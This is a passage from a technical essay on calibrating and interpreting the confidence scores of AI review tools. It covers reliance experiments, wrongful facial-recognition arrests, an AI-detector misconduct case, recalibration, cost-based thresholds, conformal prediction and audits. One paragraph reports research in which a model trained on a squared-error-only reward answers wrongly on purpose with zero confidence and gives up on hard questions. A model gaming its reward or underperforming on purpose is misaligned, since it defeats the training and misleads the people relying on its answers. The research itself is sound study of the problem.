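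For eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the advice, meaning that right advice was labelled high confidence or wrong advice was labelled low. Seven had mismatched labels, and the remaining five had a medium label. Between the first and final answers, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the matched puzzles and by 2 points on the mismatched ones. Appropriate reliance, which is roughly how often people adopted right advice and resisted wrong advice, was 0.47 on the matched puzzles and 0.25 on the mismatched ones.

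Mismatched confidence labels caused two kinds of mistake. Some participants started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice. Going by the published odds, roughly a third of them ended up wrong when the advice was labelled high confidence, compared with about one in eight when it was labelled low confidence. Psychologists call this tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice automation bias. Of the participants who started with a wrong answer and then saw correct advice labelled low confidence, roughly six in seven still finished with a wrong answer.

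Fregosi and colleagues call each matched case "calibrated", but the word usually describes a tool's advice over many cases. A tool whose advice at 0.80 is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense, yet if 0.80 counts as "high", they would call the wrong fifth of that advice "miscalibrated". They varied something closer to discrimination, and every participant saw both kinds of label from the same adviser. The 18-point difference therefore doesn't measure what a company would gain by replacing a badly calibrated tool with a well calibrated one. The puzzles also didn't rotate between conditions, so the matched ones may have been easier to improve on.

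The experiment is more convincing on the narrower point that a label changes what people do with identical information. It also suggests that users won't reliably demand better scores. On a four-point scale of usefulness, participants rated high-confidence advice 2.48 on average and low-confidence advice 1.87. Ratings for matched and mismatched advice differed much less, at 2.21 and 2.09. A vendor that judged its product by customer ratings would gain more from raising its confidence scores than from making them accurate.

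Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, which found that people sometimes made better decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it was, because people are imperfect at interpreting probabilities. Exaggerating confidence might be acceptable where a person weighs every piece of advice, but it would be a bad idea in a tool that skips human review when the score passes a threshold.

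### What people infer without a score

Some tools explain their verdicts but give no confidence score, so users have to judge the verdict from the explanation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this. Participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's token probabilities, which the participants never saw.

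The token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78 for three models. The participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right. The token probabilities contained some information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations mostly didn't convey it.

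In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and had the model write that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". People trusted the unsure answers less. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A long, fluent explanation may therefore increase a contract reviewer's trust in a verdict, just as an untested high confidence score could.

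Steyvers and colleagues simulated the obvious remedy, matching the wording of responses to the model's token probability, by keeping only the responses where the two already matched. People's estimates of whether the model was right became better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers did not improve. The participants mostly lacked the specialist knowledge the questions required, and they chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

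An accurate warning that the tool may be wrong therefore helps only someone who has another way to find the answer. A lawyer can open the contract at page 38, but a manager who has only the tool's summary can do little with "not sure" except pass the question on. The models in these experiments, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, are now old. Newer models may write more informative explanations, but readers would still need their own knowledge to correct any errors.

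### Losing trust and regaining it

People can also trust a tool too little. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when avoiding them is the worse choice. In the puzzle experiment, the first three puzzles had no wrong advice or mismatched labels, so that participants would not give up on the adviser at the start.

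By the earlier calculation, seven correct verdicts in a row offset one miss at 0.95, so trust should recover fairly quickly. But users can count a verdict as correct only if they learn that it was. When nobody checks the accepted verdicts, users hear only about the failures, through complaints. The lawyers who review low-scoring verdicts get an even worse impression. In the example above, 30% of the verdicts they see are wrong, and they could reasonably but mistakenly conclude that the whole tool is wrong that often.

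This distrust leads people to ignore scores that deserve attention. The puzzle participants discounted good advice even without any history of failure. Over a third of those who started with a wrong answer and then saw the right one with high confidence still finished with a wrong answer. Some of this may be reasonable, since high-confidence advice was often wrong in that experiment and participants who noticed had reason to discount it.

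People also read the same number differently. The researchers used words for their labels partly because one earlier study had treated 75% as high confidence and another had treated it as medium. If two reviewers of the same contract disagree about whether 75% is reassuring, one may skip a check that the other would make.

### A "100 percent match" in Reno

Facial recognition software is a review tool that examines a photograph and gives an identity as its verdict. In the early hours of 17 September 2023, security guards at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, handcuffed Jason Killinger, a truck driver who had been playing craps there, because the casino's software had matched his face to that of another man. The casino had barred that man months earlier for sleeping on the premises.

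The complaint in *Killinger v. Reno Police Officer R. Jager* (2025), written by Killinger's lawyer, Keyser-Cooper, gives one side's account of what followed, but it quotes the officer's body camera footage at length. The guards told the officer that the software had found a 100 percent match. He repeated the figure to police colleagues, his supervisor and a member of the jail staff. Nobody in the quoted conversations asks what the 100 percent measures.

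The officer took it to mean that the two men were the same person. But a records check had confirmed that both men's driving licences were valid, and the licences showed different names, dates of birth, heights and eye colours, and weights about 50 pounds apart. To explain this, he suggested to his supervisor that Killinger had a contact at the licensing office who had given him a second identity.

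This is how Bayes' rule works for a probability of exactly 1. The odds are infinite, so no contrary evidence can lower them, and every contrary fact needs a special explanation. Suppose the officer had instead started out 95% sure that Killinger was the barred man, which is odds of 19 to 1, and had considered a valid licence in another name 100 times more likely if they were different people than if they were the same. The licence would have lowered the odds to 0.19, a probability of 16%.

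The officer told Killinger that he didn't know what to think, but that "usually those systems are pretty good", and mentioned that police had used them to catch murder suspects. Those cases were weak support for this match, since detectives may have confirmed the murder matches with other evidence before making an arrest.

Killinger had better evidence of his identity close at hand. He was carrying a debit card and the casino's own player's card, both in his name, and had a pay stub and vehicle registration in his car outside. He offered the pay stub, but the officer said only fingerprints would settle the question and took him to jail to have them compared. The fingerprints identified him correctly, but only after he had been taken into custody.

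Keyser-Cooper says Killinger spent about eleven hours in custody, just under four of them in handcuffs. A doctor found bruised wrists and strained shoulders the next day. Killinger also paid a lawyer about $1,800 to fight the trespassing charge, which was eventually dismissed. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability* reported that the lawsuit had widened from the officer to the city. The lawsuit was still in progress in October 2026, when *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026) said the city's responsibility depended on how it had trained its police.

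### A "93% match" and a line-up

In August 2024, Florida police arrested Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, accusing him of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, over 300 miles away. An employee of the Jacksonville sheriff's office had run grainy security images through a facial recognition system. According to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), the employee told the investigating officer that the result was a "93% match" to Dillon.

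According to Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search*, Dillon argues in his lawsuit that such scores measure how similar two images are. A 93% similarity score is different from a 93% chance that Dillon was the man, and the difference is large when the software searches a big database. Suppose the database holds 10 million faces, and one innocent person in a million resembles the suspect closely enough to score 93% or more. About ten innocent people would reach that score. If the culprit is also in the database and scores as high, each of the eleven has about a 9% chance of being the culprit.

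Jacksonville Beach's police policy treated facial recognition results as leads for an investigation, though the lawsuit claims that officers had no clear instructions for checking them. The Jacksonville sheriff, a defendant in the lawsuit, told local news that he would throw out an officer who offered a facial recognition hit as grounds for an arrest.

As a second check, a restaurant employee picked Dillon's photograph from a line-up, and the officer used this and the software's result to obtain a warrant. *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), a statement from the ACLU, the civil liberties organisation that represents Dillon, explains why the line-up was unreliable. The software selects people who look like the suspect, so a witness is likely to pick the same person from among random faces, even if that person is innocent.

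A hypothetical example shows how little such a check adds. Suppose witnesses pick the culprit's photograph 80% of the time. They would pick an innocent person with no special resemblance from six photographs about one time in six, so a pick would multiply the odds of guilt by 4.8, raising the probability of guilt from the 9% above to 32%. If they pick an innocent lookalike 60% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.33, raising the probability to 12%. An officer would be wrong to count the software and the witness as two independent confirmations, because both rely on the same resemblance.

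The police also had evidence that did not depend on Dillon's face. An employee had described the suspect as a regular customer, but Dillon lived five hours away and told police he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. A search of licence plate readers found no sign of his car near the restaurant around the day of the crime. According to the ACLU, the police left all of this out of their request for the warrant.

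Dillon spent a night in jail and had to borrow money and pledge the title to his truck to get out. He lost income during months of prosecution, and his mugshot is still online although the prosecutor dropped the charges. Ann Liebschutz, a government affairs specialist, told News4JAX (2026) that proper care before requesting a warrant would prevent such arrests, but Dillon's lawyer considers the technology itself too unreliable for police work. Both could be right, since better images would reduce false matches and a proper investigation would catch many of the rest.

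The ACLU knows of 15 people in the United States whom police have wrongly arrested in this way. That figure doesn't give an error rate, because nobody has counted the correct matches or the mistakes that never became public.

### An essay scored 100%

A misread score can also do harm when nobody establishes whether the verdict was false. In November 2024, a professor at Adelphi University in New York gave a first-year student, Orion Newby, a zero for a history essay. The professor reported him for using AI after Turnitin returned what the report called an "AI-generated score of 100%". Newsday reported that the essay had also raised suspicion because it seemed "too advanced" for a first-year student.

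Turnitin's 100% is the share of the text it flagged as AI-written, not its certainty. Newby denied the charge and submitted results from two other detectors, which he said showed a 0% chance that AI had written the essay. If that wording was accurate, one score measured a quantity of text and the others a probability. The results still pointed to opposite conclusions, and resolving the disagreement required other kinds of evidence, such as drafts or an account from the tutor who had helped him.

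Marber (2026), the judge in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, found that the university's integrity officer had not considered the other two results. The same officer then handled the appeal against his own decision. Marber also relied on an email in which the professor encouraged Newby to contest the finding and wrote that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision. It seems the office treated the professor's report as the finding, although he was counting on the office to test the accusation.

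In January 2026, Marber annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear Newby's record, without deciding who wrote the essay. The original penalty had been a plagiarism workshop, but Newby's family spent more than $100,000 on the case, according to EdScoop.

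## How to test and improve a confidence indicator

The lawyers who checked 1,000 of the company's verdicts found that those scored 0.95 were right 90% of the time. The simplest fix is to display 0.90 whenever the tool returns 0.95. Recalibration does this for every score. It uses labelled cases to fit a rule that converts each score into the observed frequency of correct verdicts, and it leaves the model and its verdicts unchanged. The labelled cases should come from the company's own contracts, and some must be kept out of the fitting to test the rule fairly.

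### Three ways to recalibrate a score

Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(az + b))

Here q is the corrected score and z is the raw one, usually expressed as a logit or log odds. Software picks the a and b that minimize the average logarithmic loss on the labelled cases. For the company's sample, with z as the natural logarithm of the odds, the best fit is a of about 0.72 and b of about 0. This fit changes scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 to 0.89, 0.73 and 0.57. The observed shares were 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, so each corrected score is slightly off, but the ECE on these verdicts falls from 0.055 to about 0.018.

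Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. It starts from the observed share of correct verdicts at each score and merges neighbouring scores whose shares are out of order. If 72 of 100 verdicts at 0.85 were correct but only 68 of 100 at 0.90, both scores would become 140/200, or 0.70. The result is a step function that can follow any rising pattern, but it needs more labelled cases than a fixed curve does, because a step based on ten verdicts is mostly noise.

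Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by one number, T, before the softmax. In the earlier example with logits of 3 and 1, a temperature of 2 halves their difference and lowers the probability of YES from 0.88 to 0.73, without changing the preferred answer. For a yes-or-no question, this is Platt scaling with a equal to 1/T and b equal to 0, so a temperature of about 1.4 would have worked for the company.

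Simple corrections often work best. Guo and colleagues tested several corrections on an image classifier that had 100 categories and an ECE of 16.5%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.3% and isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%. A version of Platt scaling with more than 10,000 adjustable numbers raised it to 25.5%, because it fitted the quirks of the labelled images.

### Why a corrected score may still be useless

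If a correction preserves the order of the scores, it also preserves the AUROC, apart from ties. A wrong verdict that outranked a right one before the correction still does so afterwards. (With more than two possible answers, temperature scaling can reorder some verdicts, but it adds no new information about any of them.)

CVS Health's *Confidence Score Calibration Demo*, a tutorial from the US healthcare company, shows that a large improvement in ECE can mean little. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered quiz questions with an average token-based score of 0.90, but only 48% of its answers were right. An isotonic correction fitted on 1,000 answers cut the ECE on 500 others from 0.43 to 0.03. The Brier score fell from 0.421 to 0.233, but reporting 0.48 for every answer would have given 0.250, so nearly all of that gain came from lowering the average score. The exact figures deserve some caution because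 the printed examples can't all come from one isotonic fit. A raw score of 0.981 becomes 0.629, while a higher raw score of 0.997 becomes 0.538.

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports an extreme case in which confidence scores on difficult biomedical questions had an AUROC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance. The best honest correction for such scores is to replace them all with the same value.

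Finding a better confidence signal can help more than correcting a weak one. *Your Retriever Already Knows* (2026) tested ways to predict whether a search had found the right page. When the search had failed, a language model's average confidence was 0.771. Correcting the scores with Platt scaling lowered that average to 0.560, but it also narrowed the gap between successful and failed searches from 0.098 to 0.047. A method based on the search software's scores produced a gap of 0.394.

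### Recalibrating automated code revision

One wrong symbol can break an otherwise perfect code fix, but averaging a model's token probabilities hides the one doubtful symbol among hundreds of obvious ones. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 open models on repairing bugs, closing security holes and carrying out reviewers' comments. They first applied Platt scaling to the average token probability. On security repairs, judged by whether a code checker still raised an alarm, all the corrected scores for 11 of the 14 models fell within a single tenth of the scale.

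Scores based on the lowest token probability were more spread out than scores based on the average, and they usually had a lower expected calibration error (ECE). For reviewers' comments, the ECE was still mostly above 0.14. The researchers then grouped similar cases and fitted a separate Platt curve to each group. This lowered the ECE from 0.20 to 0.08 for Qwen2.5-72B and brought it to 0.10 or less for nine of the 14 models.

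Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that different kinds of edit need different corrections, but part of the poor calibration may come from a mismatch in the data. The labelled cases for bugs and security holes came from the same project as the test cases, while those for reviewers' comments came from an older collection that a language model had cleaned. In this comparison, a revision also counted as "correct" if it moved the code closer to the human version, so a score of 0.9 does not guarantee that the program works.

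### Complete files and incomplete ones

All of these corrections assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Suppose the company fits its correction on complete files, where 0.95 rightly becomes 0.90. In the next batch, a fifth of the files lack a page. The tool still returns 0.95 for them but is right only half the time. The correction turns every one of these scores into 0.90, while the share of correct verdicts is

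0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82

and only 0.50 for the incomplete files. A correction whose only input is the score can't tell the two groups apart.

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) calls this an "evidence completeness shift" and distinguishes it from ordinary changes in the mix of inputs. When only the mix changes, analysts can give more weight to the labelled cases that resemble the new ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) explains that this works if answers for the same kind of case are still as likely to be right. But a contract that has lost its amendment can look exactly like one that never had any, even though a "yes" has a different chance of being correct. The company would therefore do better to fit a separate correction for files with unread pages, or to include the number of unread pages in the correction.

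A correction fitted to answers given without evidence can also fail once evidence is added. Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, fitted an isotonic correction to answers that three models gave without documents, then supplied passages in three batches. The correction improved calibration after the first and second batches, but after the third, calibration was worse than with no correction. The correction probably kept lowering confidence scores as if the answers were still poorly informed.

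He had also pooled an easier and a harder set of questions. On the harder set, Mistral Small 4 answered only when its corrected score reached 0.7, so at least 70% of those answers should have been right, but only 45.5% were. Without the correction, 15.9% of its answers were right, but it answered almost every question, compared with 7.3% of them with the correction.

### A threshold from costs

Once a score is a real probability, the threshold follows from two costs. Let p be the chance that a verdict is correct, C the cost of a check and L the loss from an undetected error. Accepting the verdict without a check loses (1 − p) × L on average. Checking costs C, if the check always finds the error. Accepting is cheaper when

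(1 − p) × L < C, or p > 1 − C/L

If a check costs $5 and an undetected error costs $200, then C/L is 0.025 and the company should accept a result unchecked only when p exceeds 0.975. With the earlier costs of $4 and $50, the threshold is 0.92. The formula is a form of Chow's rule from 1970, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states using the cost of declining to answer as a fraction of the cost of an error.

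*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) includes reviewers' error rate in the calculation. If lawyers get 2% of the checked contracts wrong regardless of the tool's verdict, the expected cost of each check is 5 + 0.02 × 200 = 9, and the threshold falls to 0.955.

The threshold applies to the corrected probability. In the company's sample, verdicts with the highest score, 0.95, were correct 90% of the time, so no verdict meets the threshold at these costs.

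A vendor's default threshold implies how much an error costs relative to a check. Box, a file-storage company whose software extracts data from documents, suggests accepting values that score 0.90 or more. This is the right threshold if an error costs ten times as much as a check. Box tells customers to adjust the threshold to their own risk and to track how often high-scoring values are correct. Its service doesn't store the scores, so customers need to save them from the start to track this.

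### What selective prediction guarantees

In selective prediction, a tool answers when its score passes a threshold and abstains otherwise. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) set the threshold to limit the error rate among accepted verdicts. They count the accepted verdicts in labelled cases and the errors among them, then calculate a Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with those counts. For a limit of 2.5% and 95% certainty, a threshold that accepts 500 labelled verdicts with 6 errors passes because the bound is about 2.4%. With 7 errors, the bound is 2.6% and the threshold fails.

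Their system judges whether answers to factual questions are right. If its confidence is too low, it searches the web and judges again, and it abstains if its confidence is still too low. With a permitted error rate of 20%, the system accepted about 45% of a 14-billion-parameter model's verdicts on TriviaQA without a search. The company's limit is eight times stricter, so the company will probably accept far fewer verdicts from a comparable model.

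The proof covers only thresholds fixed in advance. Anyone who tries hundreds of thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes will sometimes pick one that passed by luck, so Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that accounts for this search.

No method can avoid a certain amount of abstention. In the company's sample, 220 of 1,000 verdicts were wrong. Even if the scores ranked every correct verdict above every incorrect one, the company could accept only the 780 correct verdicts and 20 of the wrong ones before the error rate passed 2.5%. It would have to send the other 200 to a lawyer. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the general formula. With an overall error rate μ and a limit α, the smallest possible share of abstentions is

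(μ − α) ÷ (1 − α) = (0.22 − 0.025) ÷ 0.975 = 0.20

and imperfect ranking adds to it.

### Conformal prediction and its average

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Suppose the company has 99 labelled contracts and wants the set to contain the right answer 95% of the time. For each contract, it records the probability the tool gave to the right answer, and finds the fifth-lowest of these 99 values. If that value is 0.30, the set for a new contract includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.30. A contract with 0.88 for "yes" and 0.12 for "no" gets only "yes". One with 0.60 and 0.40 gets both answers, so it goes to a lawyer.

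This works because the new contract is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its right answer falls below the cut-off at most 5% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the scores are uncalibrated and nobody knows how the model works, as long as the new contract could just as well have been one of the labelled ones. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the guarantee no longer holds when the new contract and the labelled ones come from different sources.

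*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the 95% is also an average, taken over possible sets of labelled cases as well as new contracts. A user could easily assume that it applies to the single answers alone. Suppose 500 of 1,000 contracts get both possible answers, one of which is always right, and the other 500 get a single answer, which is wrong in 50 cases. The sets contain the right answer for 95% of the contracts, but 10% of the single answers, which the company would act on, are wrong.

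Averages can also hide a high error rate in one group. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a single threshold was supposed to keep errors below 10%. After a moderate change in the mix of questions, at least one group exceeded that limit in 47% of repeated trials. Separate thresholds for each group help if every group has enough labelled cases. A guarantee for each individual contract would not be useful because, as *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) explains, the prediction sets would have to be too broad to be informative.

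### Altering the evidence on purpose

A labelled sample shows how a tool does on the files that happen to be in it. To find out how the tool responds to missing and conflicting evidence, the company can make such files itself. It could take 200 contracts at random, have lawyers mark the page that settles each answer, and run the tool on the original and on altered copies:

| Change to the file | What the verdict should do | What the score should do |
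|---|---|---|
| Delete the decisive page | Change to "insufficient evidence", if the gap is visible | Fall, if the tool still gives an answer |
| Add an irrelevant document | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| Add a signed, later amendment that says the opposite | Reverse | Stay high |
| Add an equally reliable source that says the opposite | Change to "sources conflict", or follow whatever other evidence there is | Fall sharply |
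| Swap the order of the documents | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| Add a second copy of one source | Stay the same | Stay the same |

The deletion test needs two versions. In the first, a careful reader could tell that something is missing, because the page numbers jump from 37 to 39 or an earlier clause mentions the amendment. In the second, the file has no trace of the lost page, so no model could detect the gap from the text, and a high score is partly excusable. But if 5% of the company's files lack an amendment that reverses the answer, even a model that reads perfectly should have an average confidence of no more than 0.95 across all the files.

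The company should also run every original twice, because some tools give different results on identical runs. If repeated runs change 1% of the verdicts and a new document order changes 12%, the order accounts for most of the 12%. Small models can fail this test badly, as the experiment with paired health pages showed.

The tests work best as a set, because a tool could pass some of them for the wrong reason. A tool that lowers its score whenever a file grows would pass the test that adds an equally reliable contradiction but fail the one that adds irrelevant documents. A score fixed at 0.95 would fail only the two tests where it should drop. A tool that raises its score for every extra passage, as the models in *NOVA* tended to do, would fail the tests that add irrelevant documents and copies.

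The company should also check whether the score changes by enough. If it drops from 0.95 to 0.85 after a deletion and only half of the remaining verdicts are right, the tool has responded to the missing evidence but is still badly overconfident. The company should therefore compare scores with accuracy separately for each kind of alteration. It should also keep these contracts out of any recalibration, because a correction fitted to them could look accurate in the test and still fail on new contracts.

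### How many accepted verdicts to audit

Tests with altered files can't show how often gaps and conflicts occur in practice. To measure that, the company has to audit real verdicts, including the accepted ones that nobody would otherwise read. If lawyers check 300 randomly chosen accepted verdicts and find no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%, because at that rate the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. When an audit finds no errors, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so showing an error rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 verdicts without an error.

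| Errors found among 300 | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

With a limit of 2.5%, the company could tolerate two errors. A tool with a true error rate of 2% would meet the limit but pass this audit only about 6% of the time, so a company that doesn't want to reject adequate tools needs a larger sample. The calculation also assumes that the verdicts are independent, which they are not if many of the contracts come from the same few templates.

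Legal document review has a routine version of this audit. Relativity's *Prompt Criteria validation statistics* defines the elusion rate as the share of rejected documents that are relevant. It also reports precision, the share of accepted documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of all relevant documents that the tool found. A tool can have a low elusion rate and still miss many relevant documents. If it rejects 95,000 of 100,000 documents with an elusion rate of 1%, it has missed 950 relevant ones. If 3,800 of the 5,000 accepted documents are relevant, its recall is only 80% (3,800 of 4,750).

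Relativity shows a 95% interval around each figure, using the two-sided Clopper–Pearson method. The interval's upper end is a little higher than the bounds above, about 1.2% for no errors in 300. Documents that the tool could not process count towards a separate error rate, so they still appear in the report. Relativity treats the lawyers' coding as correct and recommends that customers check its consistency themselves.

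### Reporting probability, completeness and agreement separately

Audits and alterations tell a company how a tool behaves in general. For a single contract, a reviewer also needs to know why the score is what it is. Three contracts with the same probability can call for different work:

| Probability | Pages read | Sources | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 40 of 40 | The contract and database agree | A senior lawyer interprets the clause |
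| 0.80 | 10 of 40 | Only one clause found | The tool reads the other pages |
| 0.80 | 40 of 40 | The contract and database disagree | Someone finds out which is current |

Under guidance from 2010, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) grades the evidence for a finding (limited, medium or robust) separately from the agreement about it (low, medium or high). The two grades together determine a level of confidence. The IPCC expresses probability on another scale, where "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%.

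Intelligence Community Directive 203, the standard for US intelligence analysis, makes a similar distinction. Its 2015 version assigns "likely" to 55–80% and "very likely" to 80–95%. It also tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them. The two standards give "likely" different ranges, which is a good reason for a review tool to print the number.

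Readers often misunderstand words for probability. David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's terms in 24 countries in 2014 and found that people placed them closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. Printing the numerical range beside the word helped. In a 2019 experiment with 924 people, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues found that readers' interpretations matched the intelligence standard 32% of the time without any guide and 66% of the time with the range in brackets after the word. Putting the definitions in a linked table or a pop-up made little difference, so defining a tool's labels on a help page probably won't help most users understand them.

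Those experiments tested the words for probability, so they don't show whether people can combine a probability with separate grades for evidence and agreement. One likely mistake is counting a gap twice. If the tool has already lowered its probability to 0.80 because it read only 10 of 40 pages, a reviewer who sees that page count and lowers the probability again will be too cautious. The display should say whether the probability already allows for the unread pages. It should also count copies of a source only once.

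### Training a model to report calibrated confidence

Developers can also build calibration into the model. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used reinforcement learning with a reward for both the answer and the stated confidence q:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the squared error behind the Brier score, so the best q is again the true chance p of being right. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This grows with p, so the model gains by giving its best answer and reporting its true chance of success.

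The result depends on how the two terms are weighted. If the reward included only the squared error, a model could avoid any penalty by deliberately answering every question wrongly and reporting a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. When they kept the reward for correctness but doubled the weight on the squared error, the expected reward for reporting the true chance p of being correct became p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is between 0 and one half. The model then gave up mostly on hard questions, where its accuracy fell from 21% to 10%, compared with a fall from 63% to 53% on easy ones.

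Tan and colleagues also connect this reward to the proposal to discourage guessing on tests by penalizing wrong answers according to a stated confidence level. Averaging the scores from such tests over all confidence levels, with more weight on the low ones, gives exactly the formula above.

The original method worked well on the kind of question used in training. Damani and colleagues took questions that require two particular paragraphs and removed neither, one or both of them, so that some of the training questions had incomplete evidence. The ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, while accuracy was 62.1% rather than 63.0%. On six other collections, the ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training. An ECE of 0.21 is still an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The researchers describe calibration on unfamiliar tasks as often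 poor in absolute terms, and the model could still report high confidence in contradictory answers.

Later methods have narrowed the gap somewhat. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) added a second number, the model's confidence in its reasoning, and penalized high values when the answer was wrong. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics and tested them on unrelated questions. The ECE was 0.16 and 0.17, compared with 0.20 and 0.22 for the earlier method. For the smaller model, however, the AUROC was only 0.54, and the Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always reporting its average accuracy of 47%. Its confidence was therefore of little use for finding errors on those questions.

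*CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence before and after it reasons. This training improved calibration on two unfamiliar question sets, including with a 30-billion-parameter model, though the confidence scores still differed from the model's accuracy. A company that buys a model trained in any of these ways still needs its own labelled contracts, because contracts are unfamiliar to a model trained on quizzes and mathematics.

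### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

Official documents mostly call for evidence that a tool works on the material it will be used on. In May 2026, the FDA published Calzone, a calibration package for medical devices that report probabilities, such as software that helps diagnose disease. The agency warns that the test data must represent the patients on whom doctors will use the device. Its description presents the package as a tool and sets no maximum calibration error for devices. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 reporting guideline for studies of medical prediction models, recommends that researchers report both calibration and discrimination.

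In 2025, Cochrane and three other organisations issued a joint position on AI in systematic reviews. Under it, authors remain responsible for the review, must disclose their use of AI, and must be able to show that it doesn't compromise the review's rigour. The position covers AI tools in general rather than confidence scores, but an author who excludes studies because of a tool's score would presumably have to show that the score is reliable enough for that purpose.

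The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, considers the case closest to the company's, in which a lawyer uses generative AI to summarize many long contracts. The lawyer need not read them all if an earlier test on a smaller set, checked by manually reading each contract, found the summaries accurate. The company would have to include contracts with amendments on page 38 in such a test and repeat it when the vendor changes the model.
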